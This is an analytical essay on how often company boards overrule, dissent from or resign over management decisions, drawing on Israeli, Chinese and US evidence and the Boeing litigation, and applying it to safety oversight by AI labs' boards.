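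*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses 4,758 pages of uncensored minutes from 11 government-backed Israeli companies, the same companies as in Schwartz-Ziv's later study of women directors. Each company supplied minutes for one calendar year between 2007 and 2009. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, which dealt with 2,459 items: 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates that required no decision. Most researchers instead infer what boards do from public events, such as a chief executive's departure, or from interviews with directors, who may exaggerate their own contribution.

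Schwartz-Ziv coded every item herself and checked the coding at least twice. For each decision, she recorded whether the result matched management's proposal fully, partly or not at all, whether management had offered at least two options, and whether any director abstained or voted differently from the rest. She separated minor initiatives, in which the board slightly changed a proposal, from major ones, in which it worked out its own course of action, as when one board spent two meetings rewriting the policy on company cars.

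| What the board did | Average of the 11 companies | Lowest and highest company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected or altered management's proposal | 2.5% of decisions | 0% and 7.9% |
| Voted without being unanimous | 3.3% of decisions | 0% and 18.8% |
| Had at least two options to choose from | 1.0% of decisions | 0% and 4.6% |
| Asked for more information | 8.0% of items | 1.0% and 21.1% |
| Took a minor initiative | 4.7% of items | 0% and 10.9% |
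| Took a major initiative | 3.4% of items | 0% and 7.7% |

The abstract of Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's 2011 working paper gives 3.3% as the rate at which boards disagreed with the chief executive. That seems to be a mistake, because the paper's text and tables give 2.5%, and 3.3% is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The published version (2013) also gives 2.5%. Both versions cover 11 companies, but NBER's digest of the research, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), gives nine, perhaps because only nine supplied committee minutes as well as board minutes. According to the working paper, boards received more updates than they made decisions, but its counts by topic add up to more decisions than updates.

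Boards overruled management on about 35 decisions (2.5%), roughly 13 of which they rejected outright. Nearly a quarter of all decisions were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, and without them the rate is about 3%. Boards overruled management most often on finance and personnel (4.5% each) and, formalities aside, least often on business matters such as new projects (1%). A decision to release an AI model is probably more like a new project than a staff bonus, but that 1% is only about two cases, too few to show much.

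Boards asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from management's proposal on 19.2% of items. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, a higher share because the average meeting covered about six items. If each item independently had a 19.2% chance of such an action, 72% of six-item meetings would include at least one.

After allowing for attendance and the directors' backgrounds, the odds that a committee overruled management were more than four times the odds for a full board. This fits the case for a small safety committee, although committees also spent more of their time on subjects such as audits and personnel, where overruling was more common anyway. Directors overruled management less often at meetings with a larger share of outside directors, who worked for neither the government nor the company. With only 11 companies, this is weak evidence, but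 it is another reason not to assume that independent directors are the ones who will vote against management.

These boards differed from a lab's board in ways that might have raised or lowered the rate. Ministers appointed the directors, who therefore had less reason to fear management than the directors in Warther's model. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting but could not be a director and so had no vote. Both facts should have made it easier for directors to say no. But the companies paid directors at most $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active.

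### What happened before the vote

Coding votes misses any disagreement that ended before the vote. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often argued against a proposal and then voted for it with everyone else. At two of the companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts, which counts as overruling. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged.

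The minutes also show directors getting their way without a vote. One young chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at running the company from day to day. As the operating figures worsened, he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a good job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him. Four of the 11 companies changed chief executive or were about to, and in at least two of these cases the board had forced a departure that looked voluntary from outside.

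Listed companies in Italy must publish the minutes when a board votes on something that could move the share price. Bonini and Lagasio (2022), in *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, examined 884 sets of these minutes from 2004 to 2016 and also found very little dissent. They suggest that the meetings may not be very effective, or that directors settle some decisions outside them. Directors who know that investors will read the minutes have a reason to disagree elsewhere, so the private Israeli minutes are probably better evidence of what directors said to one another.

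Direct observation of board meetings is even rarer. Bonini and Lagasio mention a 2018 study in which Bezemer and colleagues analysed video recordings of nine board meetings at three companies to learn how the chair influences decisions. Nine meetings would be too few to estimate how often boards overrule executives.

### How a low rate can hide influence

The table shows how much of a board's influence can be hidden when executives anticipate its reaction. It compares three hypothetical companies where management wants to carry out 100 plans in a year.

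| | Passive board | Demanding board that management can predict | Demanding board that management can't predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans the board would reject | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Plans management drops beforehand | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Plans that reach a vote | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Plans the board rejects | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Overruling rate | 2% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Plans that don't go ahead because of the board | 2 | 20 | 20 |

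The passive board and the predictable board overrule executives at almost the same rate, although the predictable board stops ten times as many plans. The two demanding boards stop the same number of plans, but one appears to be in constant conflict with management.

More generally, let *r* be the share of management's plans that the board would reject, and *f* the share of those rejections that management foresees and avoids. The overruling rate is then *r*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *rf*). If management foresees none of the rejections, the Israeli rate of 2.5% implies that the board would reject 2.5% of plans. If management foresees 77% of them, the same rate implies that the board would reject 10% of plans, and if management foresees 97%, it implies that the board would reject half.

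Executives can phone directors before a meeting to find out where they stand. In the Israeli study, each additional director at a meeting was associated with an increase of about 20% in the likelihood that the board overruled executives. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that chief executives may find it harder to win over a larger board beforehand. If so, the low rate of overruling partly reflects lobbying. But a director may also change the chief executive's mind during these calls, for example by explaining that a plan needs another month of testing.

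A low rate of overruling may also mean that directors and executives mostly agree. The directors chose the chief executive, presumably because they liked that person's judgement, and many proposals are sensible. A board that approves 39 good proposals and rejects one bad one is neither passive nor especially powerful.

Anticipated reaction makes it hard to judge new directors by how often the board overrules management. Suppose two safety-minded directors join the passive board in the table, which would now reject 20 plans a year instead of two. In the first year, management foresees only half of these rejections and withholds those plans, so 90 plans reach a vote and the board rejects ten of them, or 11%. In the second year, management foresees 18, and the rate falls back to 2.4%. Outsiders might conclude that the new directors had become less willing to oppose management, even though they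 were still stopping as many plans. A brief rise in the rate after new directors join would be better evidence of their influence than a consistently high or low rate.

To tell a powerful board from a passive one, researchers would need records from before the meeting. The most useful would be successive drafts of a proposal and anything people wrote at the time about why they changed it. If a product manager writes in an email that the safety committee won't accept a launch without two more weeks of tests, and the next draft has a later date, the committee probably caused the delay. If people write draft after draft without mentioning the directors, the directors probably have less influence. A list of withdrawn proposals would also help, but only if it gave the reasons, because a company may also drop a plan when a test fails or a customer loses interest. Even the stated reasons may be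 unreliable, since a manager can blame the board for a decision the staff will dislike.

### Boeing and risks that never come to a vote

A board can also have a low overruling rate because management never asks it to decide the most important questions. In one of the Israeli companies, the chief executive had to find a new strategic partner. He chose one and explained the choice to the directors as an update. Two meetings later, he asked them to approve only the legal paperwork.

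After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, stockholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors go ahead. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for the planes' safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that it had no procedure requiring management to report safety problems. They also alleged that managers knew of warning signs that never reached the directors. On this account, even a board full of safety-minded directors would have had no dangerous proposals to reject.

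These allegations never went to trial. The judge had to take the stockholders' factual claims as true at that stage, and the directors pointed out in *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the ruling rested on a partial record. They settled two months later without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid, according to AP's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021).

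The settlement paid Boeing $237.5 million and changed how its board worked. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee, required regular safety reports to the board, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. It also promised to have at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety. This matches the popular figure of three, although the promise covered directors' expertise rather than how they would vote.

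The board then received a lot of information. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the directors discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Even so, in January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts from the panel to repair nearby rivets. Nobody put the bolts back, recorded their removal or inspected the finished job.

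The directors already knew a good deal about the conditions behind this accident, including defective parts from the supplier that built the fuselage, a shortage of experienced workers, and repairs that Boeing had to make late in production. They also knew that some employees were wrongly certifying steps as complete, and that two years of effort had not noticeably reduced the problem. But the reports described these as risks management was already handling, and included no recommendation that the board act. A director who wanted to slow production would have had to draft a proposal and find a majority for it.

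Stockholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She found that the directors had seen no warning clear enough to make inaction a sign of bad faith. They may still have overseen safety poorly, since Delaware law doesn't treat inadequate effort alone as bad faith. She also distinguished breaking the law from taking business risks, where courts give directors much more freedom. Few laws specify when an AI model is too dangerous to release, so a court might well treat a reckless release as a business decision that went wrong. A lab's directors therefore can't count on the threat of a lawsuit to ensure that such decisions reach them.

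Most of Anthropic's decisions on Risk Reports would count as updates in a study like the Israeli one, so they would not be included in the overruling rate. Safety-minded directors who want to affect these decisions may gain more influence by changing which decisions need the board's consent than by adding another seat.

### What a lab would have to disclose

No AI lab publishes enough information to calculate how often its board overrules executives. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested a delay, but he did not say how many models it reviewed. The committee would have requested delays in 20% of its reviews if there were ten, but only 4% if there were fifty.

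A lab would first have to define a major safety decision before the year began, for example as any large training run, release of a more capable model or change to its safety policy. Otherwise it could improve its figures by changing which decisions counted as major. It would then have to report how many of these decisions went to the directors for approval, how many it only told them about, and whether it told them before or after acting. For decisions that needed approval, it would have to report how many the directors approved, changed, delayed or refused, and how many directors voted against each, without naming them. It would also need to count proposals that management withdrew or rewrote because directors objected.

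How often a board appears to overrule executives depends heavily on which decisions are counted. Suppose a lab makes 40 major safety decisions in a year and brings 12 of them to its board, which changes two and refuses one. The board overruled management on 25% of the proposals it voted on, but on only 7.5% of all major decisions. If management also withdrew four other proposals because directors objected privately, the directors changed or stopped seven of the 16 proposals meant for a vote, or 44%. A lab could therefore make its board look much stricter or more lenient by publishing only one of these percentages.

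Even complete figures would have to cover several years to show how often a board overrules management. A board that votes on 20 major decisions a year and overrules management 2.5% of the time has a 60% chance of going a year without an overruling. With a rate of 10%, the chance would still be 12%.

Yearly totals reveal far less than the minutes that Italian companies publish, so they should do less to discourage directors from speaking freely, which labs might reasonably worry about. Stockholders may also be able to get some details without the company's cooperation. Those who brought the second Boeing case used a Delaware law that lets stockholders inspect certain company records, and the board papers they obtained are why so much is known about what the directors heard. Anthropic's new public stockholders could try the same, though the Boeing stockholders went to court only after the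 door plug had blown off.

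## What recorded dissent and resignation change

A director who loses a vote can put the objection on record, resign, or carry on as before. Outsiders rarely learn about recorded objections, because most boards keep their votes private. China is the main exception. Since 2004 its listed companies have had to publish how their independent directors voted and why any of them objected, so researchers can follow what happened to the proposal, the company and the director afterwards.

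### How often Chinese directors object

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected the objections published from 2004 to 2012, counting abstentions as well as votes against. Independent directors objected to 859 proposals, and objections came up at about 0.6% of board meetings. A survey of Chinese companies found that boards considered an average of 3.6 proposals per meeting, which suggests that directors objected to roughly one proposal in 400. In the Israeli minutes, about one vote in 30 was not unanimous. Those minutes were private, but they also covered every director, not just the independent ones, so publicity may explain only part of the difference.

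About 94% of China's independent directors never objected to anything in those nine years. When someone did object, it was usually one director alone.

The researchers compared directors who had voted on the same proposal to find out who objects. Lawyers were the most likely to object, and people who ran or chaired other companies were the least likely. Directors whom newspapers mentioned often, or who sat on several boards, objected more, perhaps because a scandal would harm them more. Directors with a personal tie to the company's leaders, such as a shared home province or former employer, objected less.

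Chinese independent directors can serve only two three-year terms at a company. Those in their first term, who still needed management's goodwill to be reappointed, were about five percentage points less likely to object than those in their second. A lab that wants its directors to speak freely might therefore give them one long term instead of two short ones, at least if management has a say in reappointment.

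Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found an even stronger effect of timing. About 27% of objections came in the 60 days before either the director or the board's chair left, though these periods made up only 4% of a director's average tenure. Directors were thus about nine times as likely to object in those periods as at other times. They also objected more once the chair who had appointed them was gone. The published version (2015) explains this as the end of an exchange in which directors support management to repay whoever gave them the seat.

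Even then, the objections were mild, and directors seldom criticised management openly. Ma and Khanna did not find that lawyers objected significantly more than other directors. They used a different record, the joint opinions that a company's independent directors must issue on some matters, which may explain why their result differs.

Last-term directors objected more than first-term colleagues on the same board, but Jiang and colleagues found no such difference when they compared directors across companies. They think this is because managers are less likely to propose something dubious to directors who are ready to oppose it, although the evidence is indirect.

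### What happened after an objection

About 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. The typical board had nine members, three of them independent, so even if all three objected, they needed two more votes to defeat a proposal. Three directors making up a third of the board is the critical mass that many people recommend. But most of these proposals had a single objector, so the 92% figure is weak evidence of how often three directors who object together get their way.

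The objections had more effect outside the boardroom. In the week of an objection, the press wrote more than four times as much as usual about the company and the disputed issue. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the company's share price fell by an average of 2.0–2.6% over about a month, while Ma and Khanna put the fall at about 1%. Banks then lent the company less, and the securities regulator almost always investigated. In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of Ha Ci objected to deals that its controlling shareholders had arranged. The regulator immediately opened an investigation, named the objection as the trigger, and penalised the company and its chair.

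An outvoted minority can therefore make a difference if someone powerful pays attention to its objections. Safety-minded directors at an AI lab can't count on that, because the labs don't publish directors' votes and no regulator automatically investigates when a director objects. Shareholders might also worry much less if a director objected that a profitable model endangered the public. Most of the Chinese disputes were about takeovers, deals with related companies, accounts or appointments, where an objection was a sign that shareholders might lose money.

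Directors who objected risked losing their seats. According to Jiang and colleagues, 10.7% of objectors left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors, and companies reappointed 45% of objectors but 56% of the others. The risk of leaving early was concentrated among younger and less well-known directors. A study that Roberto (2018) quotes found that women who dissented were almost four times as likely to lose their seats as women who did not, while for men dissent less than doubled the risk. Women who dissented were more likely to lose their seats if the board had other women, possibly because the board could then lose one without looking bad. Having similar allies may therefore make a dissenter easier to replace, although people usually hope a critical mass will do the opposite.

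Researchers disagree about whether objecting helps a director's career in the long run. Jiang and colleagues found that over the next three years, objectors gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than others on the same board. Ma and Khanna found that objectors were more likely to stop being directors altogether, a loss they estimated at more than 10% of annual income. *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?* also concludes that vigilant directors are not rewarded in the long run, perhaps because companies prefer lax ones.

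Dissent benefits directors more clearly when their company gets into legal trouble. Regulators penalised about 44% of the independent directors at companies they sanctioned, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that objecting to the relevant proposals cut a director's risk to about 31%. Chinese directors seem to respond to this incentive. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* finds that they vote against management more often after a director they are connected to is punished for negligence. Few laws prohibit releasing a dangerous AI model, so a lab's directors have less reason to protect themselves this way.

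### How far the Chinese evidence applies elsewhere

Compulsory disclosure affects how many objections are recorded, because a chair who knows that the public will read about an objection has a good reason to settle it before the vote. For this reason, Khanna and Ma suggest that directors elsewhere probably dissent more often than directors in China. Disclosure also makes each objection more serious, since a director who would vote against a plan in private may not want to set off an investigation. Investors and banks react strongly partly because objections are rare, and they would probably take less notice if directors objected every month.

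State ownership is another difference. A government body or state company ultimately controlled 63% of China's listed companies at the end of 2004, and about 42% in 2012. The Communist Party regularly moves the chairs of state companies between boards, so a director who opposes a chair may be opposing someone with a political career. Jiang and colleagues found fewer objections at companies where the state was the largest shareholder.

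They also found fewer dissents where the largest shareholder, state or private, held more of the shares. This may apply more widely, since a large shareholder can influence who becomes a director. It is a reason to expect little recorded dissent at companies such as Meta and SpaceX, whose founders hold most of the votes.

### What American companies disclose when a director leaves

In the United States, a public company can keep its directors' votes private, but it has to report when a director leaves over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. Gerdes explains in *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article, that the original 1979 rule required disclosure only if the departing director described the dispute in a letter and asked for publication. Since August 2004, the company has had to disclose the dispute if one of its officers knows why the director is leaving.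 It must briefly describe the disagreement that it believes caused the departure "in whole or in part", according to the rule as quoted by Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker.

Anthropic became a public company when its stock offering closed in November 2026, so the rule now applies to it. If a director told an executive that they were resigning because the board had weakened the safety policy, Anthropic would have to disclose the disagreement. The rule does not cover the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation or its safety committee.

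Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* examined 3,825 resignations between 2016 and 2024 from the boards of large American companies in the S&P 500. The companies attributed only four of them to a disagreement. Such resignations tended to come after the conflict was already public, so investors learned little new from them.

Some disagreements go unreported. When Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, left Meta's board in 2022, the company's filing mentioned no dispute. News reports later described his disagreement with Meta's heavy spending on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that independent directors often obscure their real reasons for resigning. Directors were more likely to resign when their company was about to do badly, whatever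 reason they gave. An earlier version of the paper points out that a director who tells the truth may damage the value of their shares, their business relationships and their chances of another board seat.

The law gives directors another reason to leave quietly. A Delaware director can resign at any time, but Eckstein and Granov argue that two 2013 court decisions made resigning in protest riskier. Since then, a director who leaves a troubled company has had to worry about personal liability for abandoning it. A safety-minded director who believes a lab is about to do something reckless would be in roughly that position.

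Outsiders can't tell from an unexplained departure whether there was a dispute, let alone whether it concerned safety. Jay Kreps's departure from Anthropic's board in May 2026 is not evidence of a dispute. The directors who left OpenAI's board in 2023 did so as part of the deal that brought Sam Altman back. None of them publicly resigned over a safety decision.

### Whether resignations cause trouble or predict it

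Companies often do badly after a director resigns, which could mean that the board has lost a valuable member or that the director saw trouble coming. If resignations mainly reveal trouble, a safety-minded director who leaves may warn outsiders without changing what the company does.

In *Boardroom brawls*, Agrawal and Chen (2017) studied disputes that ended in a director's departure. According to Gerdes, who described a draft of the research, they found 181 such cases among about 1,100 resignation letters from 1994 to 2006. That is a far higher share than four in 3,825, but the sample included only directors who wrote letters, and most of the companies were small. Share prices fell significantly when the disputes became public, especially if the departing director was an insider. The companies had performed poorly before the disputes and continued to for up to a year afterwards, so the resignations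 can't fully explain the poor performance.

In a larger study, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) tried to tell whether departures cause later trouble or only warn of it. They followed 7,154 departures of independent directors from American companies between 1999 and 2010. They estimated how likely each director was to stay another year, given age, other commitments and the company's recent results, and counted a departure as a surprise if the estimate was above 75%. About 30% of departures met this test. The table shows what happened in the following 12 months.

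| Event | Average frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction of accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Expected departures, such as retirements, had no such link with later trouble. CEIBS's *Jumping off the Sinking Ship* describes a similar pattern in China, where independent directors who leave early often do so before their company's results get worse.

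Fahlenbrach and colleagues then looked at 124 directors who died in office. A death, like a resignation, removes a director suddenly, but it isn't a response to expected trouble such as a lawsuit. Companies did not have significantly more bad events after these deaths, so the researchers concluded that directors mostly leave because they see trouble coming.

That conclusion is plausible, but 124 deaths are too few to establish it. If bad events normally affect 18.8% of companies, chance alone would typically move the figure for a group of 124 by about 3.5 percentage points, which could easily hide an effect of about three points. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also mention a study by Nguyen and Nielsen of 108 sudden deaths, after which share prices fell on average, mainly because of the loss of directors who had been especially important to their boards. Losing the only machine-learning expert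 on a safety committee might similarly do more harm than losing an average director.

The best evidence that a resignation can lead to change comes from directors who criticised their company as they left. Dewally and Peck's *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010) examined 52 resignations announced in the press between 1990 and 2003. In half of them, the director cited a busy schedule, health or family. The other half involved or suggested a conflict, and included directors who gave no reason. Share prices fell by 3.1% over three days after the conflict announcements. But in the following six months, these companies changed their chief executive or other top managers more often than companies whose directors had left quietly, and their shares did better than the market.

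Dewally and Peck think that public criticism put pressure on the remaining directors to act. But they note that the directors who resigned may have left because they knew the changes were coming, or may have been blocking them, and that share prices may have been recovering from a bad period. With only 26 conflict announcements, the study can't rule these explanations out. Seven of the companies also left the stock exchange within months, two of them through bankruptcy, so a director who resigns publicly in the hope of reforming a company may be leaving one that won't survive.

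### Exit, voice and the vote a director gives up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can put pressure on the organisation, but the members who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, are often the first to go. Hirschman also noted that leaving doesn't protect people from a harm that affects everyone. A director who leaves a lab because its models might cause a catastrophe is still in as much danger and has less power to prevent it.

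Directors can also combine dissent and resignation. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* reports that directors in China who resigned had often objected beforehand to proposals about financial reporting. A threat to resign can strengthen a director's argument if executives believe it and fear the publicity, but the director can carry it out only once.

On a board of seven with three safety-minded directors, how much a resignation weakens oversight depends on who fills the seat and on whether management needs the board's permission. The table assumes, as before, that each of the other directors sides with the safety-minded ones with probability 0.2. It also assumes that everyone attends and that the chief executive can't break ties.

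| What the three directors do | Chance of halting a release already under way | Chance of blocking a release that needs approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All stay | 59% | 59% |
| One resigns and the seat stays empty | 18% | 59% |
| One resigns and an uncommitted director takes the seat | 26% | 26% |
| One resigns and a firm supporter of management takes the seat | 18% | 18% |
| All resign and the seats stay empty | 3% | 18% |

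When a release needs board approval, a resignation doesn't make it harder for the remaining opponents to block it. Three opponents on a full board of seven need one more vote, and if one of them resigns, the other two still need only one more, because a tie blocks approval. A resignation matters much more when safety-minded directors have to pass a motion of their own, which is the usual position at Anthropic. If four of the seven directors were safety-minded, losing one would leave them with three of six votes, one short of a majority.

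Suppose a safety-minded director has just lost a vote on a release and expects three more equally important votes. If an uncommitted director would take the seat, resigning lowers the chance of success in each of those votes by about 33 percentage points, so the board would halt about one fewer release on average. Resigning would then be justified only if it were almost certain to reverse the release just approved. If only one more vote were coming, a one-in-three chance of reversing that release would be enough.

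A public resignation therefore makes most sense for a director who has little influence left, for example when the other directors settle everything before meetings or are about to remove that director anyway. Resigning also does less harm if someone sympathetic chooses the successor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace one safety-minded Class T director at Anthropic with another, although it left Kreps's seat empty for months. At the OpenAI Foundation, the directors who had just outvoted the one resigning would help to choose the replacement.
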